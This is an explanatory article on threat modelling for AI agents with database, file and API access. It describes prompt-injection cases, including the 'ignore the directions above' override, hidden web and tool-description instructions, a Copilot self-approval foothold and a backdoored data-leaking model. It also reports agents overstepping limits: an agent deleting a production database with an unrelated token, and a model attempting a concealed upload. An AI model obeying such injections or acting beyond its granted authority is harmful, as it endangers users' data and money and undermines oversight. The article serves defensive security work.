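# Threat modelling for AI agents that can act on databases, files and APIs

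## What these agents are and what a threat model contains

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, together with software that acts on the model's output. The model only produces text. The software turns some of that text into database queries, file writes and requests to outside services, then returns the results to the model, which produces more text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output and puts the result into the next prompt. A threat model for such a system is a written account of what the agent can reach, who might attack it, what those attackers can and cannot do, and what must stay true even if they attack.

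In this fictional example, with invented numbers, a support agent at an online shop reads 1,000 tickets a day, and any member of the public can write one. To answer them, the agent queries a database of 200,000 customers through one service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than to a person. It works in a directory of scripts and configuration files. It issues refunds of up to $200 each through a payments API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and sends email.

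An agent's authority is everything its credentials and environment permit, whether or not a given ticket calls for it. Here, that authority far exceeds what the agent needs. Even if each of the day's tickets came from a different customer and required that customer's record, the agent would need the records of only half of one percent of the customers the account can read.

### One ticket through the loop

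*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. The support agent's loop has the same steps. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle from order 5512 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from. It holds the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the ticket.
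2. The model continues that text. Here the continuation is a tool call: the name of a tool plus arguments, in a structured format such as JSON, asking for the details of order 5512.
3. The software parses the call and runs the query under the service account.
4. The software appends the result to the context. The row shows one kettle, $35, delivered on Tuesday.
5. The model runs again on the longer context. It may write another tool call, such as a refund of $35, or a reply to the customer, which ends the turn.

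Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so 1,000 tickets a day could mean far more than 1,000 actions. Each new prompt also begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from the ticket is normally still in the prompt when the model writes its tenth call.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's step as a formula:

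aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The action a at step t is a random draw from the model f, given the user's request p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the memory M, which persists between sessions and includes the system prompt. The tilde marks the random draw, so the same ticket can produce different calls on different days. The terms to the right of the bar matter more for security, because they combine the shop's instructions, the customer's words and the database's results in one input, and any of these can change the action drawn.

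In an ordinary refund program, a programmer has written the code that looks up the order and sets the amount. The customer supplies an order number, which the program treats only as an order number. In the agent, the model writes the order number, the amount and the destination, and everything in its context can influence what it writes. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, therefore treats the model as an untrusted parser, a component that converts text, some of it hostile, into proposed actions. Software can check that a proposed refund is a number below 200, but that check cannot establish whether the shop owes the customer anything. Mellafe Zuvic audited three public toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three restrict which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether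 the values in a call are authorised.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Database engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, a database language, into a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into a query, where it runs as a command. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command.

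No equivalent cure exists for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can label the parts of a prompt. In Bolin's account, every item has a role, with priority decreasing from system to developer, user and assistant. The role indicates how much weight the model should give a text, but even a text with little weight can change the output. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but in an update the following April he called that extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

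Willison's post also introduced the term "prompt injection", which covers any text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. His example came from Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and answer "Haha pwned!!", and the model followed it. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them, but the output was the same. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user.

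In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the model will read instead of prompting it directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed that web page text invisible to a human reader could steer Microsoft's Bing chat when a user had the page open beside it. In an example from David C, a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

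Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on who counts as the user. At the fictional shop the customer is the user, so an instruction the customer writes in a ticket is direct injection, while one hidden in a supplier's PDF that the customer forwards in good faith is indirect. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, in which a lone developer's personal agent also handles customer email. There the developer is the user, so a hostile customer email is indirect injection, even if its wording is identical to that of a ticket at the shop.

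Plenty of outside text contains instructions an agent ought to follow. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe website with an instruction to bake at 350°F, which a cooking agent should follow. They therefore count an instruction as indirect injection only if it came from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the task the user authorised. This definition suits a support desk, where nearly every ticket asks for something and a filter that removed requests would leave nothing to answer. However, somebody or something has to judge whether an action serves the task. Siu and colleagues assign that judgment to an "oracle", an idealised function that real defences can only approximate.

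### The confused deputy

Injection concerns whose instructions the model follows, while a separate weakness, the confused deputy problem, concerns whose authority it uses to carry them out. This weakness is much older than language models. Its name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about an incident at Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, that let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

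The user was allowed to name a file, and the compiler was allowed to write to that directory, so nobody had broken into anything. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a customer asks for a neighbour's order history. The customer has no right to those rows, but the service account does, and the database checks only the service account's permissions. The request can succeed without hidden text or clever phrasing if the model complies. Hardy's remedy was to replace names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user could then pass the compiler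 only files the user was entitled to write. David C accepts that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed in similar ways, but calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should focus on limiting what a confused model can do.

### The five lists

*Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model as identifying the adversaries, their aims, how much of the system they can access, and which parts the defenders trust. For an agent with real authority, all of this fits in five lists.

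The first list covers assets, the things worth protecting. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a runtime for tool-using agents, includes files, credentials, stored memory, reachable outside services, the integrity of tool results, and audit logs. Logs are easy to forget, but an attacker who can alter them can hide everything else they did. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the machine itself and the cloud bill. Van hamme and colleagues start their method from this list. For each asset, they ask what the business would lose if outsiders read it, changed it or made it unavailable, then work backwards to the attacks that could cause that loss.

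The threat model then lists the attackers and the goal of each. Someone trying to cheat the company out of a $200 refund will behave differently from someone trying to steal 200,000 records, even if both begin by writing a ticket. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, proposes adding the model itself to this list and denying it any asset one would deny an attacker. The proposal is a sound reason to question each permission, but following it literally would shut down the support desk, which needs the customer database that no one would give an attacker.

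The capabilities list records what attackers can do. NIST separates query access, the ability to send a model input, from resource control, the ability to alter material the model will later read. A content contributor has only resource control, since this attacker can place text where the agent will read it but cannot query the agent directly. Analysts also have to decide how far to trust the model to resist attacks. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) assumes no resistance and gives the attacker full control over which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. A defence that holds under that assumption holds for any model. The assumption is less useful for prioritising attacks, which requires measured success rates.

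Constraints are whatever holds attackers back, such as lack of money, ignorance of the system, the risk of getting caught, or a limited number of tries. Some attackers have very few. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the attacker is a regular user with no special privileges, and the only limit on the number of queries is a rate limit, which caps how many a user can make in a given period. A rate limit gives less protection against attackers who are prepared to wait longer.

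The last list contains the security properties, which are statements that must hold even when attackers use every capability on the third list. A first draft for the shop might look like this.

| List | Support agent, first draft |
|---|---|
| Assets | 200,000 customer records; money behind the payments API; scripts and configuration files; service-account credentials; the shop's email address; logs |
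| Attackers and goals | A customer who wants an undeserved refund; a stranger who wants other people's records; a content contributor who wants the agent to send data out |
| Capabilities | Write tickets; read the replies; place text in documents that customers forward |
| Constraints | $200 cap on each refund; any limits on tickets and tool calls; the chance that staff notice |
| Security properties | No session returns another customer's rows; customer data goes only to the address on that customer's account; every refund matches a payment by the same customer |

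It also helps to write down what the threat model leaves out. *Agentao* excludes attacks on the AI model's training and attempts to copy the AI model. The shop, which rents its AI model from a supplier, could reasonably do the same.

### Properties that can fail

Ross Anderson complains in *Security Engineering* that the term "security policy" is used for collections of "managerialist platitudes". He wanted a succinct statement of the protection properties a system must have, typically a page or less. "The agent is safe" is such a platitude. No log entry could show it to be false, so it can't be tested, and an engineer learns nothing from it about what to build.

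"No session returns another customer's rows" is precise enough to test and enforce. A session is the work on one ticket, from opening to close. Each session s has one customer and each database row r has one owner, and the property requires that owner(r) = customer(s) for every row the database returns during the session. A single mismatched row disproves it, so a tester can try to produce one. An engineer can enforce the rule inside the database, where the model's output has no influence on it.

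Siu and colleagues propose four general properties for agents, some easier to check than others. Task alignment requires that the agent pursue an authorised goal, and action alignment requires that each step serve that goal. Checking either one requires a judgment about purpose. Source authorisation requires knowing which piece of text caused an action, which is hard to determine in a neural network. Data isolation requires that information flow only between parties with permission to exchange it. The shop's rule about rows is a case of data isolation narrow enough to check by comparing two identifiers.

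This property assumes that the shop identifies the customer by something more reliable than the ticket's text. If the agent relies on the name in the ticket, a thief who signs as the neighbour gets the neighbour's rows, and the property still holds because the rows' owner matches the session's customer. The property also does not cover email sent to a wrong address or money paid out in refunds. The $200 cap applies to each refund but not to the total, so one maximum refund on each of a day's tickets would come to $200,000.

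## Listing everything the agent is able to reach

The shop's first draft names the things worth protecting, but it does not record which login reaches each of them, or what else that login can do. An inventory of authority fills that gap. It gives each tool a row, in which the analyst records:

- the credential the tool uses, such as a password, key or token
- what that credential permits
- what the task needs
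- whether anyone can undo the effect
- who can write to the content the tool reads

A least-privilege policy would remove any permission a credential grants beyond what the task needs. The list's entry on who can write to each resource shows where an injection could enter. An internal database is one possible entry point if customers typed the names, addresses and order notes in it.

An agent's tools are easy to list because somebody chose them. Its credentials accumulate with much less thought, and an inventory that omits them can look complete while missing the most dangerous thing the agent can do.

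### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that grants certain permissions to whoever presents it. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its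 task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request that deleted the production volume, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

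Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, reproduces the same command and confirms that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. The token had account scope, the broadest of four levels, which covers everything in every workspace the account belongs to. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours before carrying them out, but the older API route that the agent used deleted at once, which left no chance to cancel the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite, and its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

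The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow one, so that each was "effectively root", while Abdelwahab says narrower scopes existed but the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Smith (2026) later writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an Amazon Web Services key and then tracked down the backups separately. Both companies instead describe a Railway token and a single request, even though they had reason to contradict each other, so their account is more reliable than Smith's.

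When Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a model generates such reports from whatever is in its context, and they are not independent measurements of what happened. Whatever the agent's reasoning, the deletion was possible because the token permitted it.

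Listing the token's permissions would have exposed the danger in this agent's access. The token could delete production volumes, although its purpose required only changes to web domains and the staging task did not require it at all. A list of tools would have shown only that the agent could edit code and run commands for a staging task, which sounds tolerable. The inventory would also have recorded that deleting the volume could not be undone, because the backups were stored on it.

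Crane could not have filled in that line from memory, because he did not know what the token allowed. Someone would have had to search the files for credentials and then check the token's permissions with Railway. Testing the permissions is better still. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends attempting a forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity and checking that the service itself blocks it. The tester then confirms that any temporary identity with greater permissions can perform its one intended action but no related destructive ones.

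No attacker was involved in any of this, which seems to be typical of incidents that become public. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examined 72 real agent incidents and found no attacker in 62 of them. Only two were prompt injection. Quiet theft is less likely to be reported publicly than a missing database, so these figures probably understate the attackers' share. Still, an inventory should record what the agent can do, including actions that nobody has an obvious motive to trigger.

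### Authority that nobody granted

The PocketOS token is an example of ambient authority, which a program picks up from its surroundings without anyone granting it for the task. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, examines it in agents hosted in the cloud. The usual sources are:

- **Environment variables.** The operating system passes these named values to the programs it starts, and developers often put passwords and API keys in them.
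- **Mounted secrets.** The hosting platform places files containing credentials where the program can read them.
- **Cloud roles.** An administrator attaches an identity to a machine, and software running there can then obtain credentials for that identity.
- **Network access.** The agent can contact whatever its machine can contact, including internal services that may trust any caller on the same network.

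None of these appears in the tool descriptions the model receives. Goel therefore lists the execution environment and the agent's privileges as separate parts of the system, alongside the model and its tools. A command-line tool might have no credential of its own, but every command it runs can read the environment variables.

Goel tested this with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times. The agent exposed secrets stored in its environment variables in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, it exposed none and still completed its task every time. Ten runs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but a secret that is absent from the environment cannot leak from it. Filtering hostile instructions out of files worked less well, reducing unsafe behaviour from nine runs in ten to five.

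We can't assume that an agent will ignore credentials it isn't meant to use. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports an experiment that planted an administrator's credential where four small models could find it. None of them used it in 288 runs, but this is little evidence of restraint, because none of them ever saw it and in 127 of those runs the model tried an identity other than its own.

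### Following one credential to the next

Tools that seem modest individually can be powerful in combination. If an agent can read a directory, and a file in that directory contains a database password, then the agent has database access, provided it can also open a connection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes less visible ways to gain access. An agent might take on an administrator's role, edit an access policy, or ask an unrestricted helper service to act for it. Goel gives the example of an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment, that can start a software build. The build runs elsewhere with production credentials, so the agent can use those credentials even though it never holds them.

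The inventory therefore has to proceed in rounds. Let K₀ be the set of credentials the agent starts with, including the ambient ones. Each round adds whatever credentials the current set can obtain or put to use:

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ reach(Kₙ)

The analyst stops when a round adds no new credentials. The blast radius is the most an attacker could read, change or destroy with full control of the agent. It includes everything the final set of credentials permits and whatever the agent can do without a credential. It does not measure how likely an attacker is to gain that control, so an easily manipulated model has the same blast radius as a well-behaved one if both run with the same credentials.

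Combinations also matter when no credential is transferred. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can get the agent to send out the private data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, discuss this problem in a post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Users often combine tools from several suppliers in one session, so no supplier can judge the risk alone. For example, a tool that searches email is fairly harmless if the session has no way to send data out, but it becomes dangerous if another tool can post to the web.

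### What counts as undoing

"We have backups" is the usual answer to the question of whether anyone can undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more exacting one. They sort actions into five classes:

- **No effect:** nothing outside the agent changes.
- **Restorable:** the earlier state can come back exactly.
- **Compensable:** a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost.
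- **Hard to recover:** recovery depends on a human, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can recall or make up for the effect.

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the agent or person restoring it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A backup can replace a deleted customer list, but disclosing the list is irreversible because outsiders may remember what they read.

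Restoring an earlier version can erase legitimate changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person edit it afterwards, and then restored the original. The second person's work disappeared in all eight tests. The support agent's shop would face the same problem on a larger scale, because restoring last night's database after an afternoon attack would erase that day's genuine orders.

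A backup also has to survive whatever destroys the original. As far as PocketOS could tell, its backup had not, and the company did not know it could count on Railway's offsite copy. DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, had a similar loss in February 2026. Its owner, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, had let a coding agent run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file recording what exists. The agent loaded an old copy of that file, which listed the production systems, and ran the command to destroy everything on the list. This deleted the database and every automatic snapshot the owner could see. Amazon found one more snapshot on its side and restored it 24 hours later.

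The owner now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and an automated job restores one every night and queries it to check that it works. The owner also switched on deletion protection, but acknowledges that anyone with command-line access can switch it off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets a stricter rule that no credential available to the agent should let it delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long they are kept. A backup that fails this test belongs in the inventory among the things the agent can destroy.

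### Labels that say "read-only"

The labels that tools carry are not a reliable basis for the inventory. Under MCP, a tool's supplier can mark it as read-only or destructive. The protocol's maintainers call these marks hints and point out that a dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

Labels can be missing or wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the labels on 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. About a quarter had none, and only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. That low figure doesn't mean that few tools are destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the code of a sample of registry tools and estimated that 70% of the destructive ones had neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 88%.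 Waghmare and Sufi compared labels with their own ratings and found that 10 of the 98 tools they rated irreversible were marked read-only. Their ratings are drafts, and only about half matched when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, though the review rated most of the mismatched tools as more dangerous.

The same caution applies to modes that restrict a whole agent. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and works out which of them three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes. OpenCode's Plan mode restricted the normal file-editing tool but left the command line available, so OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removed the command line, and the agent could bring about only 76 outcomes in that mode, compared with 552 in its default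 mode. An analyst who recorded both Plan modes as "read-only" would badly understate what OpenCode could do in its Plan mode.

Even a truly read-only tool should have a full row in the inventory, because anything an agent can read may end up in something it writes. For a shop with 200,000 customers, a leak of this kind is a more likely disaster than an unwanted change to the data.

### The support agent's inventory

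Suppose the shop's engineers now go through the agent's machine. They find that the agent can edit and run the scripts in its directory, so it can run any command. A configuration file there contains the password of the database owner account, left for a nightly backup script. The backups are on the database server, where the owner account can delete them. The payments account holds $300,000.

| Tool or source | Credential | What it permits | What a ticket needs | Can anyone undo it? | Who can write what it reads? |
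|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Help-desk login | Read all tickets and attachments | One ticket | Not if the text leaves the shop | Anyone, including suppliers whose PDFs customers forward |
| Database query | Service account | Read all 200,000 customers' rows; update addresses and order notes | One customer's rows | Updates: staff can restore last night's copy. Disclosure: no | Customers |
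| Files and scripts | The agent's operating-system account | Read, edit and run everything in the directory | Run one delivery-lookup script | Edits: yes, from a separate server | Engineers and the agent itself |
| Configuration file | Database owner's password | Change or delete every table and the nightly backups | Nothing | No | Customers, through the database |
| Refunds | Payments key, in an environment variable | Any number of refunds of up to $200, to any card | One refund that the shop owes | Only with help from banks or recipients | Customers, through order references |
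| Email | Mail-service key | Write to any address as the shop | One reply | No | Nobody, since the tool only sends |
| Network | None | Contact any internet address | The payments and mail services | Not once data has left | Anyone with a website |
| **Blast radius** | **All of the above** | **Read all 200,000 customers' records; destroy the database and its backups; pay out $300,000; email anyone as the shop** | **One customer's records, one refund and one reply** | **Mostly no** | **Anyone who can write a ticket** |

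The first round of the search added the owner's password to the agent's credentials, and the second added nothing. Emptying the payments account would take 1,500 refunds at the cap of $200 each. The cap holds because the payments company enforces it on the key. If the shop's refund tool enforced it instead, a script could read the key from the environment variable, contact the payments company directly and exceed the cap.

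Moving the owner's password off the machine would stop an attacker from deleting the database and its backups. The attacker could still overwrite addresses and order notes through the service account, but staff could restore them from the previous night's copy, losing only the day's genuine changes. The attacker could also read all 200,000 customers' records, because the service account can read them without the password.

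## Who might attack, from what position and for what purpose

The support agent can do the same damage whoever directs it, but some people can reach it far more easily than others. The analyst therefore groups attackers by position, meaning what they have access to. For each position, the analyst asks what an attacker can write that the agent will process, what results they can see, and what they cannot do. The shop can answer these questions from its own configuration, but it can only guess at an attacker's motives or skill.

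Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, sort attackers this way for tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Their scheme has three levels of increasing sophistication:

1. A content injector can place text in code repositories, documentation or web pages, but has no access to private repositories or to systems that require a login.
2. A tool publisher can also publish tools and "skills", which are packaged instructions that extend an agent.
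3. A network attacker can also intercept and redirect traffic.

Maloyan and Namiot assume that no attacker can change the system prompt, intercept the channel between user and agent, or reach the user's machine except through the agent.

The scheme suits a coding assistant, whose user is normally the victim. At the shop, the user may be the attacker, so the list should include ordinary users. It should also include insiders and whoever supplies the model. Attackers' real positions also don't build on each other as neatly as the levels do, since someone who controls a network may never have published a tool.

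### Outsiders who can only write text

A content contributor, whom Maloyan and Namiot call a content injector, can't see any of the agent's work unless the agent sends something back. They also can't choose when the agent reads the text they plant, or make sure it reads it at all.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns of this kind that the security company Zscaler found. The attackers could not approach any agent directly, so they first had to push their pages up the search rankings. One page posed as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The attackers would also have learned from any payment that the page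 worked.

An ordinary user can write a ticket, read the agent's reply, and use what they learn to reword the next ticket. They cannot see the agent's tool calls, and they see database rows only if the agent repeats them. They normally cannot affect another customer's session, but memory shared between users removes that protection. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which ordinary queries led an agent to store malicious records that it later retrieved while working for someone else.

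### Insiders, tool publishers and networks

An insider with a weak credential is an employee or contractor whose login permits very little. A help-desk clerk might be able to read tickets and add notes but not query the customer database. The agent can query it, so a clerk who writes the right note may get data through the agent that their own login forbids, which again makes the agent a confused deputy. Insiders also see more than customers do, including how staff handle doubtful refunds. Their main handicap is that their login links each note to their name.

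An outsider can gain an insider's access by stealing a login. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a group of AI agents to take over the credentials. An analyst should therefore assume that outsiders can gain insider access, even in a company that trusts all its staff.

A tool publisher writes the tool's code, its results, and the description that the software puts in the model's context. The publisher can see every argument the model passes to the tool. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which the description of a data-fetching tool contained instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and include them in one of the arguments, so that an ordinary call to the tool would steal them. A publisher can also wait until users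 have approved a harmless version and then change it.

Publishers cannot force anyone to install a tool, but they face little screening. Of the four coding assistants whose extensions Maloyan and Namiot compared, only GitHub Copilot had a review process. Some publishers are hostile. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

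A network attacker sits on the route between the agent and a service, for example by controlling a router or by changing the records that translate a service's name into an address. This attacker can read and change everything sent over an unprotected connection. If the connection is encrypted and the software checks the service's certificate, a file that proves the server's identity, the attacker cannot read or alter the traffic. The attacker can still block it and see which services the agent contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges.

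### The supplier of a tampered model

Some attackers plant text for the model to read, but the supplier of a tampered model changes the model itself, so the agent can misbehave even if none of the text it reads is malicious.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack called Back-Reveal. The attacker takes an open model, trains a hidden behaviour into it, and publishes the result as a specialist assistant for a profession or hobby. The behaviour stays inactive until a user's question contains certain words common in that field. The model then retrieves what the agent has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a routine search.

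Zhang and Pei tested three models in three subject areas. In every combination of model and subject, the hidden behaviour activated on more than 94% of the queries that contained the trigger words. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a customer who checked only the quality of the answers would not notice the attack. Two common filters did not prevent the theft, because they inspect the text an agent retrieves and the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

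A supplier who publishes a model for download cannot see the machines it runs on, and the attack works only if the agent both holds stored personal data and can contact arbitrary servers. The 94% figure does not reflect this weakness. Zhang and Pei accept that strict limits on outbound connections reduce the exposure. They recommend these limits, checks on the contents of outgoing requests, a separation between tools that read private memory and tools that write to the network, and proof of where a model came from. They did not test any of these defences. A company that hosts the model and rents it out is better placed than a publisher, because it receives every prompt anyway.

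A real case from October 2026 is harder to classify. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models, said that a model from its competitor Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) reports that the model did this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and that its written reasoning contained no sign of the intention. Cohere could not tell whether someone had designed the behaviour or it was an accident of training.

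Behaviour that rare is very hard to catch before deployment. Suppose the support agent makes ten tool calls per ticket, or 10,000 a day. At a rate of one in 100,000 calls, it would attempt an upload about once every ten days. A trial on 300 tickets would have about a 3% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

### What attackers want

Security engineers traditionally sort harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means data and actions are correct and authorised. Availability means the system works when people need it.

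| Goal | Property it breaks | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | Confidentiality | Copy customers' records |
| Altering or destroying data | Integrity, and availability if the data is gone | Overwrite addresses; delete the database |
| Fraud | Integrity | Collect refunds the shop does not owe |
| False output | Integrity | Have the agent give customers a fraudster's phone number |
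| Exhausting resources | Availability | Run up the model bill until the shop suspends the agent |
| Keeping a foothold | Integrity at first, then any of the three | Alter a script so that it still serves the attacker after the ticket closes |

Fraud is easy to overlook in this scheme. After a fraudulent refund, no secret has leaked, every system is running and the payment record is well formed, but the shop never owed the money. An analyst will catch this only by writing a property about money, such as the shop's rule that every refund must match a payment by the same customer. Maloyan and Namiot's own list of objectives (data theft, code injection, gaining higher privileges, denial of service and persistence) omits fraud, although the $3 licence scam targeted the coding agents they study.

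False output harms whoever relies on the agent's answer. The other campaign Zscaler described used a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative one and rank it first. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but only when Zscaler had not given them the real site for comparison.

Attackers exhaust resources for different reasons. Some want free computing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that a hacking tool sold in criminal forums runs on stolen keys, which leaves the keys' owners with the bill. Others want the agent to stop working. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that acted as a content contributor to its opponents' agents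 by putting a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script, to interfere with the AI tools that defenders use to examine code. Shahriar and colleagues cite a study that found 36 previously unknown resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

A foothold is valuable to an attacker because it outlasts the session that created it. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, patched by Microsoft in August 2025, through which planted text could induce the assistant to edit its own settings file and turn on automatic approval. Every later tool call would then run without the user's approval.

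### Whether research studies the right attackers

Shahriar and colleagues found 77 academic papers on agent attacks that state the attacker's access to the model. Of these, 51.9% assume that the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, 27.3% require no access to the model, and 20.8% give the attacker access to some or all of the model's internals. In the shop example, the attacker in roughly four out of five of these papers would be someone like an ordinary user or a content contributor.

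These percentages count papers, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that they partly reflect convenience, since a researcher can test queries without a training pipeline or special equipment. They show that many attacks need no privileged position, but not which positions real attackers occupy, and the tally has no category for an employee with a login. The goals in the literature likewise reflect what researchers try. Among 79 papers that state a goal, 65.8% include an unauthorised action, 46.8% data theft and 35.4% financial harm, and many include more than one.

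Evidence from criminal forums supports the assumption that attackers need little access, but suggests that few of them target agents yet. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools on sale from about $150 a month that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. One sample PDF contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an email address, but Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process that part of the file. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and speculates that most criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Still, at $150 a month, becoming a content contributor takes little money or skill, so the shop would be unwise to rely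 on criminals' current lack of interest.

In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun returning instructions addressed to his AI agent. Nothing in the papers or forums gave reason to expect this. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent was asked for the computer's login name, the user's email address from the code-tracking program Git, the address of the project's code, the agent's task and operating instructions, and its permitted tools. The developer's cloud queries did not require this information. He did not supply it, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did.

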